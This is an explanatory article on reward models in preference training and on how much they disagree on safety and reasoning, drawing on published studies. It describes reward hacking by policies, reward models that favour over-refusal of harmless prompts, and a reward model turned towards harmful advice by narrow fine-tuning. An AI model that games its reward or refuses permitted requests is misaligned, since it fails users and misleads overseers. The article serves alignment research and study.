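# Disagreement among reward models and its effect on preference training for safety and reasoning

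## How does a reward model's score become a training signal?

Preference training takes a language model that can already write fluent text and follow instructions, and adjusts it towards the answers that people judge to be better. Developers rely on human judgements because nobody can write down a rule for the right tone, the right amount of detail or the right moment to refuse. People cannot read every answer the model produces in training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on a sample of human judgements and use it to grade the other answers. The language model that learns from these grades is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

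Reward models built for the same purpose often score the same answers differently. How much this matters depends on how training uses the scores. Some methods use only which answer scored higher, while others also use the size of the difference.

In mathematics and code, developers can sometimes train a model without a reward model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model for correct final answers, which a verifier (a program that checks answers exactly) compared with known solutions. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The later stage of training, aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness, used a reward model. No program can check in the same way whether a refusal was appropriate, so safety training probably relies on reward models more than mathematics training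 does.

### From judgements to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. Labellers record a win, a loss or a tie, or mark on a graded scale how much better one answer is, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, which introduced a widely used test set called RewardBench. Some projects collect rankings instead. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI used rankings of four to nine answers, each of which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Most developers then keep only the winner and discard the strength of the preference. Meta used preference strength to train its Llama 2 reward model but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

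What counts as a better answer depends on the domain. In RewardBench's reasoning section, the better answer is correct code and the worse one contains a bug. In its safety section, the better answer refuses a dangerous request, but for 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, the better answer helps. Labels are also noisy. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy at 60 to 70% on some older preference datasets, because the annotators disagreed.

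To turn such labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden score r and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference:

P(first answer better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A lead of one point means 73%, two points 88% and four points 98%.

The reward model is normally a language model with its output layer replaced by a small one that produces a single number. During training, it scores the two answers of a pair separately, and its weights are adjusted to reduce the loss −log P(chosen answer better). The loss is 0.13 when the model scores the chosen answer two points above the other and about 4 when it scores it four points below, so the pairs with the largest errors affect the weights most.

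Adding a constant c to every score for a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the loss, because the formula contains only the difference between scores, and (r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) = r₁ − r₂. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, calls the zero level arbitrary for each prompt. Some developers shift the scores so that they average zero over a whole dataset, but that fixes one overall constant and leaves each prompt's zero level arbitrary. Only the margin, the score for one answer minus the score for the other, is meaningful, so a score of 7 does not by itself indicate a good answer.

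Even margins depend on Bradley–Terry's assumptions that quality lies on a single scale and that preferences are never circular, which real judgements can violate. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that when the data do not fit the model, training aims at the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, giving most weight to the pairs that the dataset compares most often. Two teams could therefore sample the same population of labellers but get different scores because they chose different pairs to compare.

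### Scalar reward models, generative reward models and LLM judges

The reward model just described is a scalar one, which takes an answer and outputs a number. A generative reward model also learns from preference pairs, but it reads both answers together and writes which is better, often after some written reasoning. An LLM judge is a general language model that developers prompt to do the same job. Lambert reproduces a typical prompt, which tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers and to finish with A, B or a tie. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) treats the three as separate families, while the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts judges among the generative reward models. Separating judges from the other two is useful here because a judge's standard comes from its prompt and general training, while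 theirs comes from a particular set of preference pairs.

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, but a generative reward model produces a written verdict. The usual workaround is to compare each new answer with a reference answer and use the probability of the verdict "this one is better" as the reward. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this method by training a scalar and a generative reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same small language model. The generative model was clearly better at ranking answers, but most of that lead disappeared when the two models supplied rewards for training, as measured by AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat quality. Part of their explanation is that the probability tends to collapse once the model has reasoned to a verdict, which makes it a poor guide to how much better the answer is.

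Their remedy was to rank the policy's answers against one another, for instance by counting wins, and to build the reward from the ranking. Scores rose from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 52.9% to 57.3% on MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They did not measure safety. The advantage of ranking is also not settled. In a November 2026 revision of the textbook, Lambert still reports that generative models and judges tend to trail scalar models on reward-model tests.

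### Three models and one pair of answers

In this example, three scalar reward models, A, B and C, score two answers to the same prompt. The last column applies the Bradley–Terry formula to each margin.

| Reward model | First answer | Second answer | Margin | Chance that the first is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5 | +2 | 88% |
| B | 2 | 1 | +1 | 73% |
| C | 3 | 7 | −4 | 2% |

Differences in score are the easiest kind of disagreement to see and the least informative. A gives the first answer 7 and B gives it 2, but each model has its own arbitrary zero for the prompt, so the five-point gap may mean nothing. Similar scores can also mislead, since B and C differ by only one point on the first answer but rank the two answers in opposite orders.

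Comparing margins removes the effect of each reward model's arbitrary zero point. The margins are +2, +1 and −4, so A and B differ mildly and C differs sharply from both. But one reward model may spread its scores more widely than another on every prompt, so C's −4 might reflect a firm judgement or just a wide scale. We can't tell which from a single pair.

Models disagree in order when they prefer different answers. Here, two of the three models prefer the first answer and one prefers the second. Shifting or stretching a model's scores doesn't change this count, but the count ignores the size of the margins, so margins of +0.01 and −0.01 would count as full disagreement. Order is the only level available for judges and generative models that return just a verdict. The choice of level changes the result for this pair, since a majority vote favours the first answer and an average of the margins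 favours the second.

### From score to policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on labelled preference pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference model, normally the policy as it was before this training. The constant β is set by the developer, and σ is the S-shaped Bradley–Terry function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). The bracket measures how much more training has raised the probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one, and the loss falls as this difference grows.

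The formula does not include a reward model's score. In the original method, people supplied the labels. In later versions, the policy writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair is labelled "chosen". *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) builds ten pairs per prompt this way and repeats the cycle as the policy changes. The label records only which answer scored higher, so A and B would produce the same label for the example pair despite their different margins, and C would reverse it. A reversed label can do more than cancel a correct one, because the DPO update is larger when the label contradicts the policy's current preference. If the policy already prefers the first answer, C's label produces a larger update than A's.

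Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses the numbers themselves. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the algorithm converts every score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Subtracting the mean removes the scores' arbitrary zero point, and dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale. In a group of two answers, only the order remains, so A and B both yield +1 and −1, while C yields −1 and +1. Larger groups keep the relative spacing of the scores but not its size, so scores of 7, 5, 5 and 5 give the same advantages as 5.1, 5, 5 and 5. A small difference that may be only noise in the reward model therefore affects training as much as a large one. Lambert discusses this bias towards prompts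 with little spread, and a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits the division. Under that variant, the advantages for the first answer would be +1 from A, +0.5 from B and −2 from C, so C's training signal would be four times as strong as B's.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method in which the policy writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score, either to show to the user or to use for further fine-tuning. The scores matter only for determining which answer ranks first. In the two-answer example, the system would keep the first answer if it used A or B, and the second if it used C.

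### The penalty for moving away, and reward hacking

A reward model learns from a limited range of answers, so its scores become less reliable as the policy starts to write differently. Developers therefore penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model. Training usually maximizes the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

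For a pair of answers, this multiplies the odds of the first against the second by e^(margin/β). With β = 1, model A would multiply those odds by about 7.4 and B by about 2.7, while C would divide them by about 55. The arbitrary constant cancels again, but the size of the margin still affects the result, so two reward models that agree on every ranking can produce different policies under this objective.

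The KL penalty exists because of reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward by exploiting errors in the reward model rather than by answering better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and optimising a policy against a separate proxy. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then fell. The penalty could limit how far the policy moved, but at a given distance it raised the proxy score with no measurable gain in the gold score. DPO needs no separate reward model but has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same kind of curve to DPO-style training, using GPT-4's comparisons of answers in place of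 the gold score.

How far a policy can safely move depends on how much preference data its reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, trained much smaller proxies on them, and optimised against the proxies. The attainable improvement grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Moving the policy further stops helping once K passes about log M, and adding data raises that limit only slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the attainable gain by about 40%.

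Their prompts were a broad mix that included code and mathematics, and they did not report safety separately. As in the 2022 experiments, the gold standard was itself a reward model. Reward hacking in these studies is therefore a growing disagreement between two reward models, one of which the experimenters treat as correct, whereas developers in ordinary training have no such reference model.

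## How much do reward models disagree on safety and on reasoning?

Developers without a gold model to check against can still compare reward models with one another, but the result depends on which models they compare. Margins varied much more on safety than on reasoning among ten reward models that one team trained in the same way. But four reward models from different developers disagreed about which answer was better more often on mathematics than on safety.

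### Ten reward models from one recipe

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same preference pairs with the same settings and ran them on the four sections of RewardBench. The models scored answers on a scale from 1 to 20. For each preference pair, they calculated the variance across the ten models of the better answer's score and of the margin between the better and worse answers. The square root of a variance, the standard deviation, gives the typical distance from the average in points.

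| RewardBench section | Margin variance (mean) | Margin variance (median) | Score variance (mean) | Score variance (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1.56 | 0.85 | 5.56 | 5.14 |
| Reasoning | 0.09 | 0.01 | 4.71 | 4.44 |
| Chat | 2.37 | 1.38 | 4.22 | 3.81 |
| Chat-Hard | 0.80 | 0.24 | 4.95 | 4.53 |

The score variances are all similar, with safety highest, and correspond to a standard deviation of a little over two points. Much of this variance comes from the arbitrary zero point of each reward model's scores, which cancels out when one score is subtracted from another to get a margin. The margin variances differ far more, and the mean margin variance on safety is about 17 times that on reasoning.

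The standard deviation of the margin across the ten models is roughly 1.25 points on safety and 0.3 points on reasoning. Suppose the models give a pair an average margin of two points, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to an 88% chance that the first answer is better. Margins one standard deviation below and above that average would correspond to chances of 68% and 96% on safety, and 85% and 91% on reasoning.

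The two halves of the table also indicate how strongly the scores for a pair's two answers correlate across models. If the worse answer's score varies as much as the better one's, the correlation is about 0.99 on reasoning, 0.86 on safety and 0.72 on chat. On reasoning, a model that scores the correct answer higher than other models do also scores the incorrect answer higher, by almost the same amount.

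### One backbone, ten output layers

The ten reward models are far from independent, because they share one network and differ only in their output layers, or heads. An appendix to a related paper by the same group, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), describes how they were trained. The group first trained one complete reward model, built on Google's small language model Gemma-2B-IT, with about 50,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets, some of them collected for safety and some for reasoning. They then added nine more heads, froze the rest of the network (the backbone), and trained only the ten heads for half a pass through the data.

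Each head has 2,048 weights, one for each number in the backbone's internal representation of an answer. If z₁ and z₂ are the representations of the two answers and wᵢ is the list of weights in head i, then

margin from head i = wᵢ · (z₁ − z₂)

All ten heads receive the same z₁ and z₂, so if the backbone's representation does not encode a bug in a program, no head can penalise the bug. The heads also train on the same pairs in the same order. They differ only in their starting weights and in the original head's earlier training.

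Even that difference would shrink with longer training. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex for a single linear layer on fixed inputs, so all ten heads are moving towards the same best-fitting margins, and part of the spread in the table reflects how early training stopped. Banerjee and colleagues' design holds fixed most of what could make preferences vary, although they interpret the spread as "meaningful variance in learned preferences". Ten models with separately trained backbones would probably disagree more, but neither paper measures how much more.

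The design also explains why the scores vary so much more than the margins. Each training step changes a head's weights only in the direction of z₁ − z₂. Anything the two answers share, such as the prompt, cancels in that difference, so training barely changes the corresponding part of the random starting weights. That part raises or lowers both scores together.

### Are the reasoning pairs just easy?

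The rest of the table offers weak support for the idea that the reasoning margins vary so little because the pairs are easy and every model scores the better answer higher. Easy pairs do not in general produce stable margins. The Chat section draws on several subsets with "easy" or "medium" in their names, yet its margin variance is the largest of the four sections and about three times that of Chat-Hard.

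The similarity of the two answers may better explain the difference in variance. Doubling the distance between z₁ and z₂ doubles every head's margin and quadruples the variance. In the reasoning section, the correct and the buggy program can be nearly identical, so their representations probably lie close together. In the safety section, a refusal and an answer that complies share little text. Even if the heads differed from one another equally in both sections, the variance would then be small on reasoning and large on safety. Neither paper tests this explanation or breaks the variance down by difficulty.

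If similarity is the reason, the heads may still disagree about which answer is better, even with a small variance. Their agreement depends on the spread of the margins relative to the average margin, and the table doesn't report the average. Suppose the ten margins follow a bell curve. On a reasoning pair with an average margin of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, about 37% of heads would score the other answer higher. On a safety pair with an average margin of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.25, fewer than 1% would. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that relative preferences are much more consistent on reasoning. That is true of the size of the margins, but it is true of which answer scores higher only if typical reasoning margins are well above 0.3.

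Easy pairs, meaning those with a large average margin compared with the spread, may well explain the stable verdicts on reasoning, but they do not explain the small variance. Counting how many of the ten heads reverse each pair would settle whether they explain the stability.

### Four reward models from different developers

Margins are hard to compare across developers because each reward model has its own scale. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten public reward models to score the same one-word answers to one question. The average score ranged from about −30 to about 17 across models, and the variance of a model's scores ranged from under 0.001 to about 12. Comparing which answer each model prefers avoids this problem.

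Wu and Lu report how often each of four small reward models preferred the better answer on RewardBench 2. They needed these figures to develop a system that chooses a reward model for each preference pair during training. Each of the four models starts from a different general language model, or base model: Mistral, Llama, Gemma or Qwen. Two of them, the GRM models, come from the same developer.

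| Reward model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-RM | 75.4% | 59.2% | 78.8% | 85.1% | 75.6% |
| GRM-Llama (3 billion parameters) | 84.3% | 68.4% | 81.2% | 96.0% | 95.7% |
| GRM-Gemma (2 billion) | 80.0% | 67.4% | 79.0% | 97.6% | 90.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen (0.6 billion) | 77.6% | 70.9% | 90.1% | 92.7% | 92.4% |

GRM-Gemma is the most accurate of the four models on safety but third on maths. Skywork-Qwen, with only 0.6 billion parameters, leads on maths by almost nine points but is third on safety. Accuracy on maths spans 11 points, mostly because Skywork-Qwen is so far ahead of the other three models, which are within 2.5 points of one another. The range on safety is about as wide, at 12.5 points, but there it comes from one model being much worse than the other three, which are within five points of one another.

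Accuracies do not directly give the rate of disagreement, because two models with the same accuracy may make the same mistakes or entirely different ones. They do set limits on it. With only two answers to choose from, two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If their accuracies are a and b, then

|a − b| ≤ rate of disagreement ≤ (1 − a) + (1 − b)

The lower limit applies when the weaker model makes every mistake that the stronger one makes. The upper limit applies when they have no mistakes in common. If the upper limit is more than 100%, the two models must share some mistakes. For Mistral-RM and Skywork-Qwen on maths, with accuracies of 78.8% and 90.1%, the disagreement rate lies between 11.3% and 31.2%.

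The rate of disagreement is most uncertain when two models have similar accuracies. The two GRM models are about two points apart on maths, yet they could disagree on between 2% and 40% of the pairs. On safety, where both are right at least 96% of the time, they can disagree on at most 6.4%. Reward models must therefore almost always agree on the preferred answer when the test pairs are easy, whatever effect easy pairs have on the margins. For example, two models that are each 99% accurate can disagree on at most 2% of pairs.

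### Does maths divide the four models more than safety?

The limits for single pairs of models are too wide to answer this, but Wu and Lu also report the accuracy of a majority vote among the four, which narrows them. Their percentages imply 372 maths pairs and 1,000 safety pairs. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the numbers of preference pairs that exactly one, two or three of the models get wrong. No preference pair defeats all four, because Wu and Lu removed such cases from the test. Four models can be matched against each other in six ways. If one model is wrong, or three are, three of the six matchings disagree, and if two are wrong, four do. For N preference pairs, the average rate of disagreement between two models is therefore

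(3e₁ + 4e₂ + 3e₃) / 6N

On maths the four models make 264 mistakes between them, so e₁ + 2e₂ + 3e₃ = 264, where eₖ is the number of preference pairs that exactly k models get wrong. The majority vote is wrong on 53 pairs. It must be wrong wherever three models are wrong, and it may be wrong on some of the two-against-two ties, so e₃ ≤ 53 ≤ e₂ + e₃. The average disagreement on maths is therefore between 17% and 31%. The same calculation for safety, with 286 individual mistakes and 35 by the majority, gives between 8% and 13%. The ranges do not overlap, so the models disagreed more about maths than about safety on these preference pairs.

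Removing the cases that all four models got wrong weakens the comparison with ordinary training. The models agreed on those cases, so dropping them raised every accuracy score and every rate of disagreement. If the models shared many more mistakes on maths than on safety, restoring the missing cases would narrow the gap and might close it.

### Agreement on answers that a policy wrote

Benchmark designers choose pairs in which one answer is clearly better. In training, the policy writes both answers, and they may be equally good or equally bad. Nguyen and colleagues measured agreement on policy-written pairs in their work on switching between reward models. They compared four models' preferences among answers that Llama-3-8B had written to MMLU, a large set of exam questions across many subjects. Qwen's agreement was 0.77 with Zephyr, 0.58 with Eurus and 0.43 with OLMo.

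These figures are F1 scores, which treat one model's preferences as correct and measure how well the other model reproduces them. An F1 score equals the rate of agreement if both models prefer the first-listed answer half the time. Under that assumption, Qwen disagreed with Zephyr on 23% of pairs, with Eurus on 42% and with OLMo on 57%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Two features of the experiment make such low agreement less surprising. When both answers reach the same result, neither may be better, and the models' preferences then have little to do with reasoning. The four models are also chat models, not purpose-trained reward models, and the score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. Every additional word lowers that probability, so the score depends partly on the answer's length and on how closely it matches the wording the model tends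 to produce.

Differences in ability probably also contribute to the disagreement. Qwen is 15 to 20 points more accurate than Eurus and OLMo on RewardBench's reasoning section, but nearly 40 points less accurate on chat. Nguyen and colleagues found still more disagreement on WildChat, a collection of real users' requests, and attributed it to its more varied prompts. They did not measure safety separately.

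### Agreement on value judgements

Safety judgements depend partly on values, which Christian and colleagues tested more directly, although not with safety prompts. They had ten reward models, all ranked highly on RewardBench, score about 7,500 answers to the question of what "single thing, person, or concept" is the greatest ever. The answers came from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two Wikipedia subjects they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made 1.8 million such choices, which gave the researchers a human ranking for comparison.

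Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and people, with individual models' agreement with people ranging from 0.22 to 0.39. Ignoring ties, these averages mean that two reward models order about 22% of item pairs differently, and a reward model and the human ranking order about 35% differently.

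The reward models were thus closer to one another than to people. Part of the gap between models and people may come from how they were compared. The website's visitors are not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and they answered for themselves, whereas the models were asked to name the greatest thing ever. Those differences can't explain the disagreement among the models, which all received the same question. Five of the ten ranked "Unconditional love" first, one chose "Sports bra", and another chose the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

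Two of these ten models are the GRM models that Wu and Lu tested. They come from the same developer, and their accuracies are within about two points of each other on both maths and safety. Christian and colleagues had both models score every token (a word or piece of a word) in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma version gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The Llama version put "freedom" first and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. So reward models with similar accuracy on a benchmark can give very different scores to answers that the benchmark does not contain. But single words are unusual answers, and a policy in ordinary training would seldom answer such a question with a fragment of code.

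### Why the recipe makes such a difference

A reward model must represent the error in an incorrect solution before it can prefer the correct one. Whether it does depends mainly on the base model and the training data. Banerjee and colleagues held both fixed, so their ten heads could only weight the same information differently. The four models in Wu and Lu's pool differ in both. Skywork-Qwen's lead on maths despite its size probably owes much to its data. Its developers assembled 40 million preference pairs, 800 times as many as Banerjee and colleagues used. A developer who retrains only the output layer would see almost none of this variation.

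Christian and colleagues found some direct evidence for the role of the base model. Reward models with the same base model ranked tokens more similarly, even after the researchers accounted for their RewardBench leaderboard positions. The additional effect was small, with a coefficient of 0.05, compared with 0.69 for leaderboard position.

On safety, by contrast, heads on a single backbone differ by more than a point in their margins, yet three of the four separately developed models choose the better answer at least 92% of the time. If safety margins are usually large, a shift of one or two points would not change the preferred answer, which could explain both results. The published table does not include the average margins needed to confirm this.

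If that explanation is right, the effect depends on the training method. DPO uses only the label for which answer is preferred, so it would turn most of these differing safety margins into identical labels. Under the KL-penalised objective with β = 1, an extra 1.25 points of margin multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 3.5, while the 0.3 points typical of reasoning multiply them by 1.35.

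## What are reward models disagreeing about?

Before acting on a disagreement between reward models, a developer needs to know what it is about, which rates of disagreement don't show. If two reward models score different answers to an arithmetic problem highest, the developer can work out the correct answer, but there may be no equivalent check when they differ on whether to explain how to pick a lock. Disagreements on safety are mostly about when and how to refuse. Disagreements on reasoning come partly from errors about correctness and partly from differences in how the models reward length, tone and confidence.

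### When to refuse

RewardBench's safety section has 740 preference pairs. The better answer is a refusal in 490 of them. Of these, 200 involve requests for dangerous or offensive text, 136 come from a list of questions that language models should decline, and 154 come from XSTest, a test of whether models can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. The other 250 pairs, also from XSTest, have harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

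When Lambert and colleagues ran the test in 2024, some reward models handled both kinds of prompt well, some leaned towards refusal on everything, and some towards compliance on everything. The table gives the share of pairs on which each of six models preferred the better answer.

| Reward model | Dangerous requests (should refuse) | Offensive requests (should refuse) | XSTest harmful (should refuse) | XSTest harmless (should help) |
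|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93.0% | 97.0% | 100.0% | 87.2% |
| Tülu-2-DPO-70B | 82.0% | 89.0% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| StableLM-2-12B-Chat | 93.0% | 95.0% | 91.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0% | 83.0% | 80.5% | 41.6% |
| UltraRM-13B | 18.0% | 21.0% | 66.2% | 94.8% |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 25.0% | 61.0% | 51.3% | 92.4% |

Random guessing would score about 50% in every column. Qwen1.5 and UltraRM each score far above 50% on one kind of prompt and below it on another, a pattern that a general lean towards refusing or helping would produce. The gaps between their accuracies mean that the two models must prefer different answers on at least 75% of the dangerous requests and at least 53% of the harmless ones.

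An overall safety score can hide a reward model's lean toward refusing or helping. A reward model that always preferred the refusal would get 490 of the 740 pairs right, or 66%, while one that always preferred to help would get 34%. StableLM and Tülu have similar overall safety scores, 82.6% and 83.9%, but differ by 34 points on the harmless prompts. If a developer used each model to label the harmless-prompt pairs for DPO, at least a third of the labels would be opposite, and training on StableLM's labels would encourage far more over-refusal.

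Leading reward models no longer differ this crudely. Most of the small ones that Wu and Lu tested rarely chose the wrong safety answer. The remaining disagreements are more likely to involve requests where the right response is less obvious.

### How to refuse

A reward model can also prefer one kind of refusal to another. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of responding to a doubtful request: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, a vague partial answer and a full answer. Five reward models scored the responses, and GPT-4o graded them as an LLM judge. To make the scores comparable, Zheng and colleagues converted each one to the number of standard deviations above or below the scoring model's average.

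Each request appeared on its own, with a benign motive, and with a malicious one. For example, a user might want classic jokes for a coffee-table book or to use against a particular group. For 45 harmless-looking requests, most of the reward models favoured full or partial answers when the motive was benign and flat or reasoned refusals when it was malicious. The models therefore agreed fairly well when the user's motive was stated.

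The reward models agreed less on 440 requests that look harmful. Two of them, QRM-Gemma and a Tülu model, ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower. Zheng and colleagues did not train a policy on either of those two, but such a policy would probably learn to answer requests that training on the other reward models would lead it to decline.

Several reward models also scored the vague partial answer lowest of the refusals. In a separate study, 480 people rated 3,840 exchanges and liked the vague partial answer best of the four kinds of refusal. It lowered their positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reward models undervalue it.

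That conclusion is open to dispute. The study defines a partial answer as one that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague, with no acknowledgement that anything is withheld. A developer who cares about candour has a reason to penalise such answers, even if users find them pleasant. The participants, all in the United States and playing assigned roles, also preferred full compliance when their role was malicious, so their ratings are a poor guide to what a safe model should do.

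### Bias, morality and ethics

A model that does well on one kind of value judgement may do poorly on another. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested twenty-seven models, some of them chat models trained with DPO, on safety, moral norms, ethical reasoning and social bias, and studied five in depth. The first three columns of the table give accuracy. The last gives how often the model scored a sentence higher with a female pronoun than with a male one, calculated from the log-odds in the paper.

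| Reward model | Safety | Moral norms | Ethics | Female pronoun preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 92.2% | 91.3% | 71.8% | 27% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 84.8% | 89.8% | 73.8% | 51% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 88.3% | 89.8% | 70.3% | 47% |
| InternLM2-7B | 87.9% | 88.0% | 75.1% | 60% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 84.0% | 95.1% | 72.1% | 65% |

Of the five reward models, Eurus is best on moral norms and worst on safety, while InternLM2 is best on ethics and worst on moral norms. Within safety, four of the five are least accurate on pairs about discrimination, scoring between 76% and 86%.

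Reward models can disagree on one measure of gender bias and agree on another. The two sentences in each pair of the pronoun test differ only in the pronoun, so neither is better. Yet Skywork scores the male version higher in 73% of pairs and Eurus scores the female version higher in 65%, so they disagree on at least 38% of pairs. Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that the direction of the preference depends on the individual training run. Another test pairs a sentence that fits a gender stereotype with one that contradicts it. All five models tend to score the stereotypical sentence higher, and ArmoRM, which is almost neutral on pronouns, has the strongest tendency.

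Some of the apparent disagreement about ethics came from how the test posed its questions rather than from differences in moral judgement. In one part, the reward model had to prefer the morally acceptable of two actions, but the prompt never asked for an acceptable action. On correctly matched pairs, the five models' accuracies ranged from 39% to 89%. When the prompt included an instruction, all five scored between 96% and 99.6%, and INF-ORM rose from the lowest score, 39%, to 99.6%.

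### Values from the base model

Reward models disagree for several reasons even when the wording is clear, and one of those reasons is present before preference training begins. Across the models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested, the base model's family predicted avoidance of racial and religious stereotypes better than RewardBench rank did. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such differences by following up the earlier contrast between "love" and "freedom" in the two GRM models.

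Ten public reward models scored words from two psychology word lists as answers to 54 versions of a question about the best or worst thing ever. One list covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills". The other covers communion, the forming of relationships, with words such as "family" and "friends". When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The effect was medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations.

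The base models show the same difference in the probabilities they assign to these words. Christian and colleagues confirmed this with a formula that treats the gap between two language models as a reward. It comes from solving the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty for the score r:

r = β · log(π₂ / π₁) + constant

where π₁ is the probability under the first language model and π₂ the probability under the second. This is the reward that would turn the first model into the second. They weighted it so that very rare words would not dominate, and calculated the reward that would turn Gemma models into Llama models. "Freedom" scored above "love" in all 21 combinations of model sizes.

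One experiment isolated the effect of the base model by training reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed for about the first third of training, then levelled off and never closed. With a second dataset, reducing the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 pairs. A Qwen-based reward model still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

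More data alone may not remove the disagreement. The two public GRM models, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their training method preserves the base model's ability to write text and may also preserve its values, but nobody has tested that explanation separately.

These controlled runs are good evidence that the base model can cause disagreement even when the preference data are the same. But they measured one-word answers and included no harmful requests. A reward model that favours "freedom" might also favour answering risky questions, but that is a guess.

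### Training data that reverses a preference

Differences in preference data can also make reward models disagree, sometimes even when the differences are small. Lambert and colleagues compared two versions of the chat model Zephyr that differ only in how the developers filtered the preference data. One scored 74.3% on RewardBench's safety section and the other 61.0%, a gap they link to the removal of refusals from the data.

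In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) deliberately produced a much larger change. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Researchers had already found it in language models but not in purpose-trained reward models.

Puri and Prakash further trained a leading Llama-based reward model on either 1,000 pairs of medical advice or 1,000 pairs of financial advice, with the harmful answer labelled as better. They tested it on 799 new pairs in eight fields, including law, careers and home repairs, written by a different language model. The original reward model preferred the sound advice every time. After the medical training it preferred the harmful advice in 87.6% of pairs, and after the financial training in more than 95%. A Qwen-based reward model changed almost as much.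 In a control run, both answers were sound and the politer one was labelled as better. The resulting model preferred harmful advice in only 9.5% of the test pairs, so further training on a narrow dataset does not by itself cause the reversal.

The original and altered models therefore disagree on nearly every advice pair, but their scores on the safety section of RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, differ only modestly. The Llama-based model fell from 96.3% to 89.8% after the financial training and to 85.3% after the medical training. The benchmark mainly tests how a reward model treats harmful requests, while the advice pairs contain harmful answers to ordinary requests. A reward model can evidently lose its ability to judge such answers and still keep most of its ability to handle harmful requests.

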